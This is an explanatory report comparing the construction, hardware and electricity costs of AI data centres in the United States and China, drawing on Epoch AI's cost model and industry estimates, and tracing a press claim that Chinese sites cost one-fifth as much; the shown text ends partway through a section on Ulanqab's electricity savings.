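# Data-centre construction costs and the competition between the United States and China over AI infrastructure

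## What does an AI data centre cost, and what is the money spent on?

An AI data centre houses the computers on which companies develop and run artificial-intelligence models, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. The newest sites are very large, and several companies are planning sites of one gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) or more. One gigawatt is the entire output of a typical nuclear power plant, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The United States and China together had about two-thirds of the world's large-operator data-centre capacity in 2025, according to the consultancy McKinsey.

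China can build and power AI data centres for less than the United States can, but American firms can buy better chips, which account for most of the cost. How much China's saving matters therefore depends on how the total divides between chips, construction and power. Working that out takes some care, because published figures for "the cost of a data centre" range from under $10 million to almost $50 million per megawatt (MW) and mostly don't count the same things.

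### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site over a high-voltage line and enters a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional American layout, in which a 34,500-volt network carries the power across the campus and more transformers lower the voltage to 480 at the computer hall. Batteries cover short interruptions and diesel generators cover long ones. Power supplies inside the servers then convert the alternating current into the direct current that chips need. Some energy turns to heat at every step.

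The hall contains racks, which are cabinets of servers, network switches and storage devices. An AI server, often called a node, holds several AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), plus ordinary processors to supervise them and fast links to other nodes. Commercial nodes commonly have eight GPUs and draw 10 to 20 times as much power as a traditional server. Nvidia's newer NVL72 systems pack 72 GPUs into one rack. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the power draw of a recent version at about 142 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a traditional rack. Operators now pipe liquid coolant directly to the chips to remove the resulting heat.

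Beside each AI chip sits high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that feeds it data. It is not a minor accessory. HBM made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in a May 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, up from 52% at the start of 2024. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on the AI industry.)

The cost of an AI data centre has two parts. *Hardware cost* is what the owner pays for servers and networking, including the AI chips and their memory. *Non-chip cost* is everything else: land, the building, electrical and cooling plant, the grid connection, electricity, staff and upkeep. The term "non-chip" is slightly imprecise, since memory and network switches count as hardware cost. The *facility* is the building with its electrical and cooling plant but without the servers.

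The computers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by processing vast amounts of data, which can take months of continuous running for the most capable models (frontier AI). Inference uses a finished model to answer prompts, run searches or write text. Both consume *compute*, the amount of calculation that a set of chips can perform. Neither keeps the machines at their rated maximum power all the time. Newkirk and colleagues report that nodes draw 70 to 80% of that maximum on average during large training runs.

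Power figures need the same care as money figures, because several different numbers can accurately describe the same site. *IT power* is the power that the servers can draw, excluding cooling and losses. Power usage effectiveness, or *PUE*, is the site's total electricity use divided by that of its servers, so a perfect site would score 1.0. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, a site that draws 200 MW in total at a PUE of 1.2 supports about 167 MW of IT power, or some 1,170 racks. The GPUs themselves account for only about 40% of an AI data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A site also needs more capacity than it ordinarily uses. In the model of Newkirk and colleagues, the nodes at a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs draw about 91 MW on average and 106 MW at most, but the site's power system must be able to deliver 131 MW to allow for cooling in hot weather and a safety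 margin.

*Export controls* are US rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, which limits the servers a Chinese site can contain. McKinsey notes that data centres in China therefore generally use less capable chips, which need more electricity for each unit of compute.

### Turning purchases into a yearly cost

Servers go out of date within a few years, buildings last much longer, and electricity bills never stop. Simply adding up the purchase prices would ignore the running costs and would treat a dollar of concrete like a dollar of chips, although the chips need replacing far sooner. The usual remedy is an *annualised cost*: yearly running cost plus each purchase spread over its life at a stated interest rate. The multiplier that does the spreading is the capital recovery factor (CRF),

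$$\text{CRF} = \frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1}$$

where *r* is the interest rate and *n* the life in years. It is the same sum a bank does for a mortgage: borrow one dollar, repay it in *n* equal yearly instalments, and the CRF is the size of each instalment.

Take an interest rate of 7%, with a life of five years for servers and twelve for buildings, purely as an illustration. For the servers,

$$\frac{0.07 \times 1.07^{5}}{1.07^{5}-1} = \frac{0.0982}{0.4026} \approx 0.24$$

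and for the buildings,

$$\frac{0.07 \times 1.07^{12}}{1.07^{12}-1} = \frac{0.1577}{1.2522} \approx 0.13$$

These match the factors in Epoch AI's cost model, 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for facilities, though other combinations of rate and life give the same values. With these factors, a billion dollars of servers costs about $240 million a year, and a billion dollars of building costs about $130 million. A dollar saved on construction therefore saves only a little over half as much a year as a dollar saved on servers, so comparisons of up-front prices overstate the value of cheap construction.

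### Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site

Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published the most useful public breakdown of these costs in May 2026. Their model covers a typical US site with 1 GW of IT power, filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks and owned and run by a hyperscaler (a company that operates very large data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Alibaba). In the model, the site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, for an annualised total of about $8.5 billion, or $8.5 million per MW.

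Servers are the largest item, at 60% of the annualised total, or about $5.1 billion a year. Epoch AI multiplies the number of racks that fit within 1 GW by a price per rack from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It counts the rest of SemiAnalysis's computing-cluster cost as networking.

To estimate the cost of the facility, Epoch AI averages construction prices from the consultancy Turner & Townsend across the main US markets and adds 7 to 10% for liquid cooling. It counts substations and the fibre-optic cables linking the site to the outside world separately. For land, it multiplies a typical acreage per MW, drawn from 18 large sites, by an average price per acre. Land doesn't wear out, so its yearly cost is only the return the money could have earned elsewhere.

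A site with 1,000 MW of IT power, a PUE of 1.14 and an average utilisation of 71% draws 1,000 × 1.14 × 0.71 ≈ 809 MW of electricity on average. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, that comes to 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost about $590 million at 8.34 cents each. An analyst quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives a much higher yearly bill of $1.3 billion, which is what a full gigawatt costs if it runs all year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

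Maintenance, staff, water and taxes account for roughly $0.3 billion of the $0.9 billion in running costs. Epoch AI assumes no sales tax, because most states exempt data-centre equipment, and reduces property tax to reflect the discounts that large sites receive.

Van Nieuwerburgh attributes about two-thirds of the up-front cost of an AI campus to IT equipment, and Epoch AI's separate database of the largest AI sites gives nearly the same ratio ($30 billion out of $44 billion per GW of server power). Two-thirds of $38 billion is about $25 billion, which leaves $13 billion for everything else. Applying the recovery factors gives annual costs of $6.0 billion for hardware and $1.7 billion for the other capital. Adding $0.9 billion of running costs brings the total to $8.6 billion a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's $8.5 billion to within rounding.

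The server share in the table is Epoch AI's figure. The other rows are rounded results of the arithmetic above, accurate to within a few percentage points at best.

| Item | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including AI chips and memory | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Networking inside the site | $0.9 billion | about 10% |
| Facility, substations, outside cabling, land | $1.6 billion | about 19% |
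| Electricity | $0.6 billion | about 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, water, taxes | $0.3 billion | about 4% |
| **Hardware cost** | **$6.0 billion** | **about 70%** |
| **Non-chip cost** | **$2.5 billion** | **about 30%** |

Other estimates of the up-front split would raise or lower that 70%. Bank of America, whose figures Phillips-Robins and colleagues reproduce, puts IT equipment at 80% of capital spending, which would raise the hardware share of the annual bill to nearly 80%. A Bloomberg estimate for a site near Abilene in Texas, reported in Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026), attributes only $17.1 billion of about $30 billion to chips and servers. The same calculation then gives a hardware share of around 60%. But Bloomberg used the upper end of the development estimates and included a $2.8 billion reserve for overruns, so its non-chip costs are probably high for a typical site.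 It is reasonable to assume that hardware makes up 70% of the annual bill and everything else 30%.

Epoch AI's model assumes that the grid supplies all the power, but about 30% of planned US data centres are expected to generate some on site, according to an analysis by the energy research firm Cleanview that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. On-site generation would probably raise the facility cost. The model also prices only one kind of server, and that choice has a large effect on the estimate. An earlier version, for a 100 MW site with older H100 systems, came to $10.8 million per MW a year, although some of the difference from the current estimate reflects scale and updated prices. The assumed life of the hardware has an even larger effect. At three years, the annual total would be about $13 billion. Contracts are mostly private, so outsiders don't know what discounts the largest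 buyers get.

The model also excludes the cost of delay, because it gives only the yearly cost of a site that already exists. Developers care about *time to power* too, which is the time from project approval until the first chips are running.

### Why published prices per megawatt disagree

Much of the difference between cost estimates comes from what they include. The property firm JLL publishes prices for the shell and core of a 50 MW air-cooled building, without land or IT equipment, and advises adding 10% for liquid cooling. Turner & Townsend's *Data Center Construction Cost Index 2025-2026* also covers only construction. Cushman & Wakefield, another property firm, estimates the full cost of developing a new site, excluding chips. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports the firm's range for the United States and Canada as $8.9 million to $23.3 million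 per MW, and Exame gives the average as $17.6 million. Adding servers roughly doubles or triples the cost per MW.

Cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI's database shows a typical cost of $44 billion per GW of server power, but about $30 billion per GW of total facility power for the same sites. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per GW of total power is equivalent to about $49 billion per GW of IT power, nearly 30% higher than the $38 billion in Epoch AI's cost model. Without that conversion, the two estimates look close. Part of the gap may come from his pricing a newer Nvidia rack.

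The total changes with newer chips. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a 1 GW site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site's 3,557 racks, at $9.1 million each, would cost about $32 billion, so hardware would still make up a little over two-thirds of the up-front cost.

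Leaving the servers out of a data centre's cost raises the share of everything else. McKinsey models a site whose tenants bring their own computers, and finds that utilities make up 55% of the cost in eastern China. In Epoch AI's model of an American site, which includes the servers, electricity is about 7%. The difference arises mainly because McKinsey's figure excludes chips; national prices explain little of it. Applying the 55% to the whole cost of AI computing would greatly overstate the importance of cheap power.

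China's savings on construction and electricity apply to the smaller part of the annual bill, about $2.5 billion out of $8.5 billion at American prices. Halving every item in that part would lower the total by roughly 15%. A 10% discount on the hardware would save about as much as free electricity.

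## How much cheaper is construction in China?

A data centre in China probably costs 35 to 55% less to build than a similar one in the United States. A much lower figure, one-fifth of the American cost, appeared in the press in November 2026. One campus in Inner Mongolia may have been that cheap, but typical Chinese sites cost more than twice as much per MW.

### Prices per megawatt

Developers rarely publish what they pay, so any comparison depends mostly on averages that consultancies compile. Turner & Townsend's construction index covers both countries. *Singapore ranked world’s 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* (Ngo, 2025) gives Shanghai's cost in the 2025 index as $6.12 per watt. *Rush to Build AI Data Centers Pushes Global Infrastructure to Limits* (Nasni Consultants) gives Silicon Valley's as $13.3 per watt, which makes Shanghai 54% cheaper. This comparison probably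 overstates the national gap, because Silicon Valley is one of the most expensive markets in the index and developers are putting the biggest AI campuses in cheaper places, such as Abilene, Texas.

Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 Asia-Pacific guide puts the cost of building a medium-specification data centre in mainland China at $5.6 million to $8.6 million per MW, with a middle figure of $7.1 million, according to TechNode Global. That middle figure is 60% below the firm's American average of $17.6 million, but the American average probably includes items that the Chinese figure leaves out.

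*How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, assumes that construction costs $6 million per MW in China and $10 million in the United States, which makes China 40% cheaper. Both figures are rounded and come from the middle of wider ranges. They are per MW of total site power, about 90% of which reaches the servers, so the costs per MW of IT power are about $6.7 million and $11.1 million.

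An American AI site costs about $13 million per MW, excluding hardware, based on Epoch AI's cost model. The lowest Chinese estimate is a construction cost below $3 million per MW for Galaxy, a campus in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab. Edison's *China Is Building a Massive AI Data Center to Rival America’s Stargate* attributes that estimate to SemiAnalysis.

| Estimate | Date | Scope | Type of MW | China, $ million per MW | United States, $ million per MW |
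|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner & Townsend, from Ngo and Nasni Consultants | Nov 2025 | Construction, air-cooled | Probably IT power | 6.1 (Shanghai) | 13.3 (Silicon Valley) |
| Cushman & Wakefield, from TechNode Global | 2026 | Construction, medium specification | Probably IT power | 5.6–8.6, middle 7.1 | – |
| Cushman & Wakefield, American guide | 2026 | Full development of a new site, without chips | Probably IT power | – | 8.9–23.3, average 17.6 |
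| ChinaTalk | Around the start of 2026 | Construction, assumed values | Total site power | 5.5–6.5, central 6 | 8–12, central 10 |
| Epoch AI, by subtraction | May 2026 | Facility with liquid cooling, substations, outside cabling, land | IT power | – | About 13 |
| SemiAnalysis on Galaxy, from Edison | Nov 2026 | Construction of one campus | Probably IT power | Under 3 | About 15 (implied) |

Apart from Galaxy, the central Chinese figures are all between $6 million and a little over $7 million per MW of IT power, while most of the American ones are between $11 million and $13 million.

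### The "one-fifth" claim

CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*, reported from Ulanqab, cites experts in the Financial Times who say Chinese data centres cost "about one-fifth" as much as those in the U.S. It gives America's higher land and labour costs as one reason.

The Financial Times did run an article about Ulanqab, by Olcott and Wu, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الصين تسابق الزمن لبناء المزيد من مراكز البيانات* ("China races against time to build more data centres"). The Arabic text doesn't contain the claim. It gives a different figure, a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction in Ulanqab costs about 20% less than in China's large cities. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben*, a Hungarian account of the Financial Times's reporting, gives the same estimate and the same comparison with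 Chinese cities. Both versions then immediately compare Chinese and American building times, so a hurried reader could easily have mistaken 20% less than in large Chinese cities for 20% of the American cost.

The CBS figure may instead have come from SemiAnalysis, which published an account of a visit to Galaxy on 7 November 2026. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports that the owner delivered the first 120 MW within a year "at a fifth of US costs". That is very close to the CBS wording, and it concerns the same city. Olcott and Wu also rely on SemiAnalysis for their figures on national capacity, so the estimate could have reached CBS through the Financial Times, perhaps in a sentence that the Arabic version dropped. This seems somewhat more likely than a misreading of Goldman's 20%, but the published sources don't establish which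 explanation is correct.

Whatever its origin, "one-fifth of the American cost" is an actual estimate for one campus, and CBS applied it to the whole country. Changing it to "one-fifth less than the American cost" would not fix it, because that would put Chinese construction at roughly $9 million to $10 million per MW, above the top of Cushman & Wakefield's range.

Goldman's estimate gives a rough check on Galaxy's reported cost. Taking 20% off both the Turner & Townsend price for Shanghai and Cushman & Wakefield's middle figure gives $4.9 million to $5.7 million per MW for an ordinary site in Ulanqab, about 40 to 50% of the American cost. Galaxy's reported cost is little more than half of that range.

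Some of the difference probably comes from the campus's ownership. Its owner, Envision, is a Chinese maker of wind turbines and batteries that designed the campus's low-voltage power modules, made its battery storage and co-designed its prefabricated substation. A company that supplies its own equipment need not pay another manufacturer's profit margin. Tan and colleagues also found that returns on such projects are thin, but that Envision also benefits because its data centres create demand for its power and equipment.

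The estimate may also leave out costs that an American budget would include. Edison warns that Galaxy and the Abilene campus differ in cooling design and construction scope. According to Analysys Mason (2026), operators of AI clusters in countries with reliable grids often don't install enough diesel generators to carry the full load, which lowers the cost per MW considerably. The implied American benchmark of $15 million is also high. Against $12 million, Galaxy would cost a quarter as much.

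### Why Chinese construction is cheaper

**Wages.** Labour is the most obvious cause, although direct comparisons of construction pay are hard to find. According to ChinaTalk, people who operate data centres earn more than $120,000 a year in the United States and about $22,000 in China. If builders' wages differ by the same ratio, and site labour makes up 30% of an American facility's cost (an illustrative share), paying Chinese wages for the same hours would cut the total by about 24%, roughly half of the observed discount. At that share, even free labour would leave 70% of the cost, so wages alone can't explain Galaxy.

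American developers are also short of skilled workers, which raises wages further. Electricians work 30 to 40% of the hours on a US data-centre project, according to *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), another SemiAnalysis study. The developer Crusoe raised wages by 30% to attract workers to Abilene, where more than 9,000 people worked at the peak. SemiAnalysis expects a shortage of electricians in 2027, with Texas and Ohio among the worst affected. In the industrial zone around Galaxy, by contrast, nearly 30,000 construction workers were working on 22 data-centre projects when Tan and colleagues visited.

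**Land.** Cheap land probably matters much less than the CBS report implies. A farmer in Ulanqab received just over 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for 0.7 hectares, or about $43,000 per hectare, according to Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc biến thủ phủ khoai tây thành trung tâm AI*. At that price, a campus that used a generous full hectare per MW would spend less than 1% of a typical Chinese construction budget on land. The payment was compensation to the farmer, and a developer may pay the local government a different price. But even at ten times the price, land would cost only about $0.4 million per MW, while the gap between the two countries is around $5 million per MW.

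**Electrical and cooling equipment.** China manufactures its own transformers, switchgear (the switches and breakers that control and protect circuits) and chillers. Few public prices exist for identical items in both countries, but one American figure suggests that the gap is wide. According to Bontigui and colleagues, the equipment maker Vertiv has historically sold about $3.5 million of equipment per MW of data centre, which is more than the entire reported cost of Galaxy per MW. Envision either obtained comparable equipment for a fraction of the price or installed much less of it.

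Some evidence supports the second explanation. Galaxy has no central chiller plant, and its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop. This design is common in Inner Mongolia, where the cold climate makes it practical. Most American operators keep a chiller for their air-cooled equipment and for flexibility. In one 5 MW hall, Envision is also testing solid-state transformers, which replace several pieces of conventional equipment by converting the grid's 10,000-volt alternating current directly into 800-volt direct current for the racks. This is only a pilot, but direct-current power is already much more common in China than in the United States. About a quarter of the Chinese data centres built in the past decade use it, while about 97% of American ones use alternating-current backup systems, according to Tan and colleagues.

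Leaving out a chiller saves money, but the saving depends on the climate and the design, and an American developer in a cold state could do the same. This saving should therefore be given little weight in a comparison of identical buildings.

Equipment sellers are also in a stronger position in the United States, where buyers have little room to bargain. Switchgear and transformers can take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and Vertiv's modular systems take more than a year. Bontigui and colleagues found that Vertiv, Schneider and Siemens have begun setting minimum order sizes and favouring big projects.

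**Standard designs.** Repeating a design saves engineering work and lets suppliers make the same parts in bulk. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes modular data centres as the standard approach in China and reports that the internet company Tencent was already using its third generation of them in 2014. Tan and colleagues, also writing for SemiAnalysis, report that Chinese developers rarely build in a fully modular way, because labour is plentiful. Both accounts can be true if developers use standard layouts and some factory-made parts, such as Galaxy's substation, but still do much of the assembly on site. Neither account quantifies the saving.

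Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese data-centre developers compete heavily on price and that many halls are vacant. Industrial groups from energy, construction and electrical equipment keep entering the business even though returns are poor. Low rents give developers a strong reason to press their contractors for lower prices.

They can also make contractors wait for their money. *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026) reports that GDS, one of the largest independent Chinese operators, expects to carry out about 12 billion yuan of construction in 2026 but pay only 8.5 billion in cash that year, leaving the other 3.5 billion to be paid later. This is closer to a loan from the builders than to a price cut. At 5% interest, a year's delay would be worth about 175 million yuan, or 1.5% of the year's construction.

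Thin margins are a less secure advantage than cheap labour or equipment. If weaker developers left the market and rents recovered, Chinese construction prices could rise without any change in the cost of labour or materials.

**Local subsidies.** The best-documented subsidies have little to do with construction. The eastern city of Wuhu has offered to cover up to 30% of the cost of AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape*. Olcott and Wu report that data centres using Chinese processors also get better tax treatment and discounts on electricity and water. These measures lower hardware or running costs, so they don't belong in the construction discount.

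### What could narrow the gap

The midpoints of the main estimates are about $6.6 million per MW in China and $12 million in the United States, which would make construction 45% cheaper in China. Several developments could narrow this gap, though none by much.

American developers are moving work from the building site into factories, where workers wire and test whole electrical rooms or cooling units before trucks take them to the site. Bontigui and colleagues tested vendors' claims about this method with their own model and found that it shortens construction by about 36%, or seven to nine months, and lowers the cost by about 8% per MW. Taking 8% off the American cost of $12 million per MW would shrink China's discount from 45% to about 40%. The real effect would be smaller, because many American projects already use factory-made sections, so current prices partly reflect the saving.

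Prefabrication saves less money than time, partly because the vendor still has to do the work and charges for it. Vertiv can sell about $7 million of equipment per MW when it supplies a full modular system, twice its historical figure. Transport is cheap. Moving an oversized load 500 miles costs $6,000 to $7,000, so moving two of Schneider's 500-kilowatt power modules, which weigh 50,000 pounds each, would add roughly $13,000 per MW. Permits for very large loads are a bigger problem, since each state can take one to three weeks to review the route.

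Imported equipment could bring some of Asia's lower prices to American sites, but tariffs take back part of the saving. Suppose, for illustration, that an Asian factory sells $3.5 million worth of American equipment for 40% less, or $2.1 million. A 25% tariff would raise the price to about $2.6 million, and a 50% tariff to $3.15 million. At 67%, the saving would disappear. In general, a tariff of

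$$t = \frac{d}{1-d}$$

cancels a discount of *d*, ignoring freight. With no tariff at all, the buyer in this example would save $1.4 million per MW, and China's overall discount would fall to about 38%. Imports can't close the gap, because American workers still have to install the equipment at American wages. Technical rules limit them too. Generators, for instance, may need emissions controls specific to the local market. Given the long waits for American switchgear and transformers, some buyers may care more about an import's delivery date than its price.

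Dense AI racks need liquid cooling in both countries. If the American premium of 7 to 10% applied equally in China, the discount would not change. If Chinese developers instead paid the same premium in dollars, about $1.2 million per MW at the top of that range, the discount would fall to about 41%. The premium is uncertain because extensive global benchmarks for AI facilities don't exist yet, according to Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends*. Building's *Power availability cited as major barrier in survey of data centre sector* reported that 83% of experts in the firm's survey thought the supply chain was poorly equipped to deliver advanced cooling. Prices could therefore move in either direction as suppliers catch up.

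Recent price trends have favoured China. The cost per watt of conventional air-cooled data centres rose 5.5% in Turner & Townsend's 2025 index, while Tan and colleagues report that construction costs in China keep falling. If these trends continue, modules and imports may only slow the growth of the cost gap.

### A like-for-like range

A defensible estimate is that data centres cost 35 to 55% less to build in China than facilities of similar specification in the United States, with 45% as a reasonable central value. The gap is 35% between the highest of the central Chinese estimates ($7.1 million) and the low end of the usual American range ($11 million), and 53% between the lowest Chinese estimate ($6.1 million) and the high end of the American range ($13 million). An ordinary site in Ulanqab could be 50 to 60% cheaper than an average American one, but part of that difference would come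 from choosing an inexpensive region.

Construction is very likely substantially cheaper in China, because the Turner & Townsend, Cushman & Wakefield and ChinaTalk figures all show lower costs there and the causes are plausible. The size of the discount is much less certain, because the estimates use different specifications and some may draw on the same underlying market data. The American figures are less reliable than the Chinese ones. If Cushman & Wakefield's American average of $17.6 million covered the same items as its Chinese figure, the discount would be about 60%. A firm estimate would need itemised budgets for the same design in both countries, with the same backup power and cooling.

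In Epoch AI's model, the facility and land for an American AI data centre cost $1.6 million per MW a year. A discount of 35 to 55% would save $0.6 million to $0.9 million of that, or roughly 7 to 10% of the data centre's total annual cost.

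## How much do electricity prices matter?

Data centres at China's cheapest sites pay about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for electricity, while large American users typically pay 8 to 10 cents. In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site, that difference saves less than 3% of the annual cost, while cheaper construction saves 7 to 10%. China's bigger advantage is that it has more spare power, which mainly affects how many data centres it can run rather than what each one costs.

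### What data centres pay

Electricity in Ulanqab costs 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kWh, or 4.7 to 5.2 US cents, according to Chen's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. A data-centre employee there gave the state-run newspaper Global Times the figure of 0.32 yuan. Caixin Global's *How to Balance Deployment of Power-Hungry Data Centers?* (2025) reports lower offers in Inner Mongolia, of 0.26 yuan (3.9 cents), and Mint's *Is cheap energy the key to China gaining AI supremacy?* cites official figures of around 3 cents for Chinese data centres.

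These are prices for favoured sites in regions with surplus power. Elsewhere in China, electricity can cost more than in much of the United States. Under the August 2026 grid tariff published by the Pingdingshan government, in the inland province of Henan, the largest users pay about 0.64 yuan per kWh plus 30.4 yuan a month for each kilowatt of peak demand. A site that averages 71% of its peak would pay a total of about 0.70 yuan (10.3 cents) per kWh. Prices on the east coast are probably higher. A second Global Times article describes a price of 0.36 yuan in Zhongwei, a data-centre hub in the north-western region of Ningxia, as about 45% of eastern levels, which implies an eastern price of roughly 0.80 yuan (12 cents).

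Baidu's finance chief, Henry He, gave a much wider range at an investor conference. *China could be the ‘big winner’ in the AI race* (Gordon, 2026) reports that he put power at 5 cents in western China, 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai and 40 cents in some parts of the United States. The first figure fits the other evidence, but the second and third look too high for a data centre. Henan's tariff is only about 18 cents even in the most expensive hours of the day, and no American state had an average industrial price above 32 cents in 2025.

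American prices also vary widely by region. *2025 Electricity Price Map* (Knakmuhs, 2026) lists average industrial prices for every state, from 5.9 cents in New Mexico to 31.5 cents in Hawaii. Texas averaged 6.55 cents.

| Place | Cents per kWh | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | 4.7–5.2 | Reported local price, 2026 |
| Zhongwei | 5.3 | Direct wind and solar supply, 2026 |
| Henan | About 10.3 | Grid tariff with demand charge, August 2026 |
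| Eastern China | About 12 | Implied by Global Times, 2026 |
| Texas | 6.6 | Industrial average, 2025 |
| Ohio | 8.5 | Industrial average, 2025 |
| Virginia | 9.5 | Industrial average, 2025 |
| California | 21.6 | Industrial average, 2025 |
| United States, Epoch AI's input | 8.3 | 2024 industrial prices, weighted by data-centre projects |
| United States, latest month | 9.6 | Industrial average, August 2026 |

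American industrial electricity prices rose 7.3% in the year to August, according to the latest figure from the US government's energy statistics agency, the EIA (*Electricity Monthly Update*, 2026). Some data-centre states have had much steeper increases. Facilities Dive (2026) reports that average prices across all types of customer rose 26% in Virginia and 22% in Ohio in the year to February.

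Large technology companies also sign long-term contracts with wind and solar developers, but the contract prices can understate what the buyer pays for electricity overall. According to pv magazine's *Uncertainty looms as U.S. solar PPA prices climb for second straight quarter* (2026), competitive solar offers were 4.9 cents per kWh in Texas, 8.1 cents on the PJM grid, which serves Virginia and much of the Midwest, and 11.5 cents in New England. The Texas price is about the same as Ulanqab's, but it covers only the solar farm's output, so the buyer still has to pay for delivery and for power at night. According to SemiAnalysis, buyers on the PJM grid also pay to keep plants ready for peak hours, a charge Texas doesn't have.

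Contract prices may rise further. LevelTen Energy's *LevelTen North American PPA Price Index, Q2 2026* (2026) shows that solar prices fell 4.8% in the second quarter, but wind prices were 17.5% higher than a year earlier. New projects had to qualify for federal tax credits by 4 July 2026, so the supply of subsidised projects will shrink.

### Direct supply and discounts for Chinese chips

Western China sometimes has more wind and solar power than it can use or send elsewhere, so grid operators have to turn wind and solar farms down, wasting electricity that costs almost nothing to produce. The rating agency Dagong Credit reports that China used 94.3% of its potential wind output in 2025, down from 95.9% a year earlier, with a similar fall for solar. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds that the largest data-centre clusters are in regions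 where this waste is worst.

One way to use the surplus is "green direct connection", in which a wind or solar farm supplies a data centre over a dedicated line. The data centre avoids some of the public grid's charges, and the generator gains a steady customer. China's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 promotes the arrangement, which the previous plan did not mention. According to Zhao, Fan and Han in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, a project in Zhongwei that combines a 500 MW solar plant with a planned 1.5 GW wind farm should cut the price to 0.36 yuan, about 20% below the local average.

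Data centres with a direct supply of wind and solar power still need the grid. In Ulanqab, the data-centre company Centrin Data has 300 MW of wind and solar capacity on a 16-kilometre private line, with 45 MW of battery storage. Global Times reports that the company expects to use 848 million kWh a year from this system, an average of 97 MW. At that yield, Epoch AI's 1 GW site would need about 2.5 GW of wind and solar capacity to match its yearly consumption, and would still run short on calm nights. Caixin Global reports that such local supply could provide at most 40% of a large data centre's electricity.

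Some provinces also subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cut these sites' bills by up to half, according to The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Sites with foreign chips don't qualify, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China subsidies reduce bills for those not using AI Nvidia chips*. The provinces acted after technology companies complained about the cost of running domestic chips, most of which need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. Part of the subsidy therefore only offsets the cost of that extra electricity.

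The discount brings the price down to about 0.4 yuan, or 5.6 cents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*. That is above the 0.35 yuan now reported for Ulanqab, which may already include some support, so it would be a mistake to halve the Ulanqab price again.

### What cheaper electricity saves

Epoch AI's 1 GW site spends $0.59 billion a year, or 7% of its total cost, on 7.09 billion kWh at 8.34 cents each. Paying 5.2 cents instead, the top of the Ulanqab range, would save

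$$7.09 \text{ billion} \times (\$0.0834 - \$0.052) \approx \$0.22 \text{ billion}$$

a year, or 2.6% of the total. This compares identical sites, without the extra electricity that less efficient Chinese chips would use.

Each one-cent change in the electricity price changes the annual cost by $71 million, or about 0.8%. The Chinese site saves about $0.1 billion, or 1.1%, compared with the average industrial price in Texas, and $0.31 billion, or 3.7%, compared with the American average for August 2026. If it paid 3 cents, it would save $0.38 billion, or 4.5%, compared with Epoch AI's price. A site on Henan's tariff would pay about $0.14 billion more than the American one.

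Chinese sources often make electricity sound far more important than this by giving its share of operating costs alone. Dagong Credit puts that share at 60 to 70%, and Global Times gives a similar figure. The share is also about two-thirds in Epoch AI's model ($0.59 billion of $0.9 billion a year), but operating costs are only a tenth of the annual total.

Gordon reports an estimate by He that power can make up about 35% of the cost of inference. This is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's model, in which electricity would have to cost about 60 cents per kWh to reach that share. He may have been describing older or cheaper servers, or leaving out part of their purchase price. Electricity's share would rise if chips became much cheaper, but at current prices 35% is unrealistic for a new Nvidia site.

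Staff and water costs matter even less. If a 1 GW site employed 500 people, an illustrative number, the pay gap of nearly $100,000 per worker in ChinaTalk's figures would save the Chinese site about $50 million a year, or 0.6% of the total. If a site used a litre of water for every kWh and paid $2 per cubic metre, also illustrative numbers, its water bill would be $14 million a year. Ulanqab's cold climate reduces the need for evaporative cooling, so operators there can use less water, but this saves them very little money.

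### Does Ulanqab save 5 billion yuan a year?

The manager of Alibaba Cloud's data centre in Ulanqab told Chen that a site there saves 5 billion yuan ($741 million) a year on electricity compared with one of the same size in "other cities". Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) connects the claim to a 1 GW data centre that uses 8.8 billion kWh a year. Dividing the saving by that consumption gives a price gap of 0.57 yuan per kWh, so the other cities would have to charge about 0.9 yuan per kWh.

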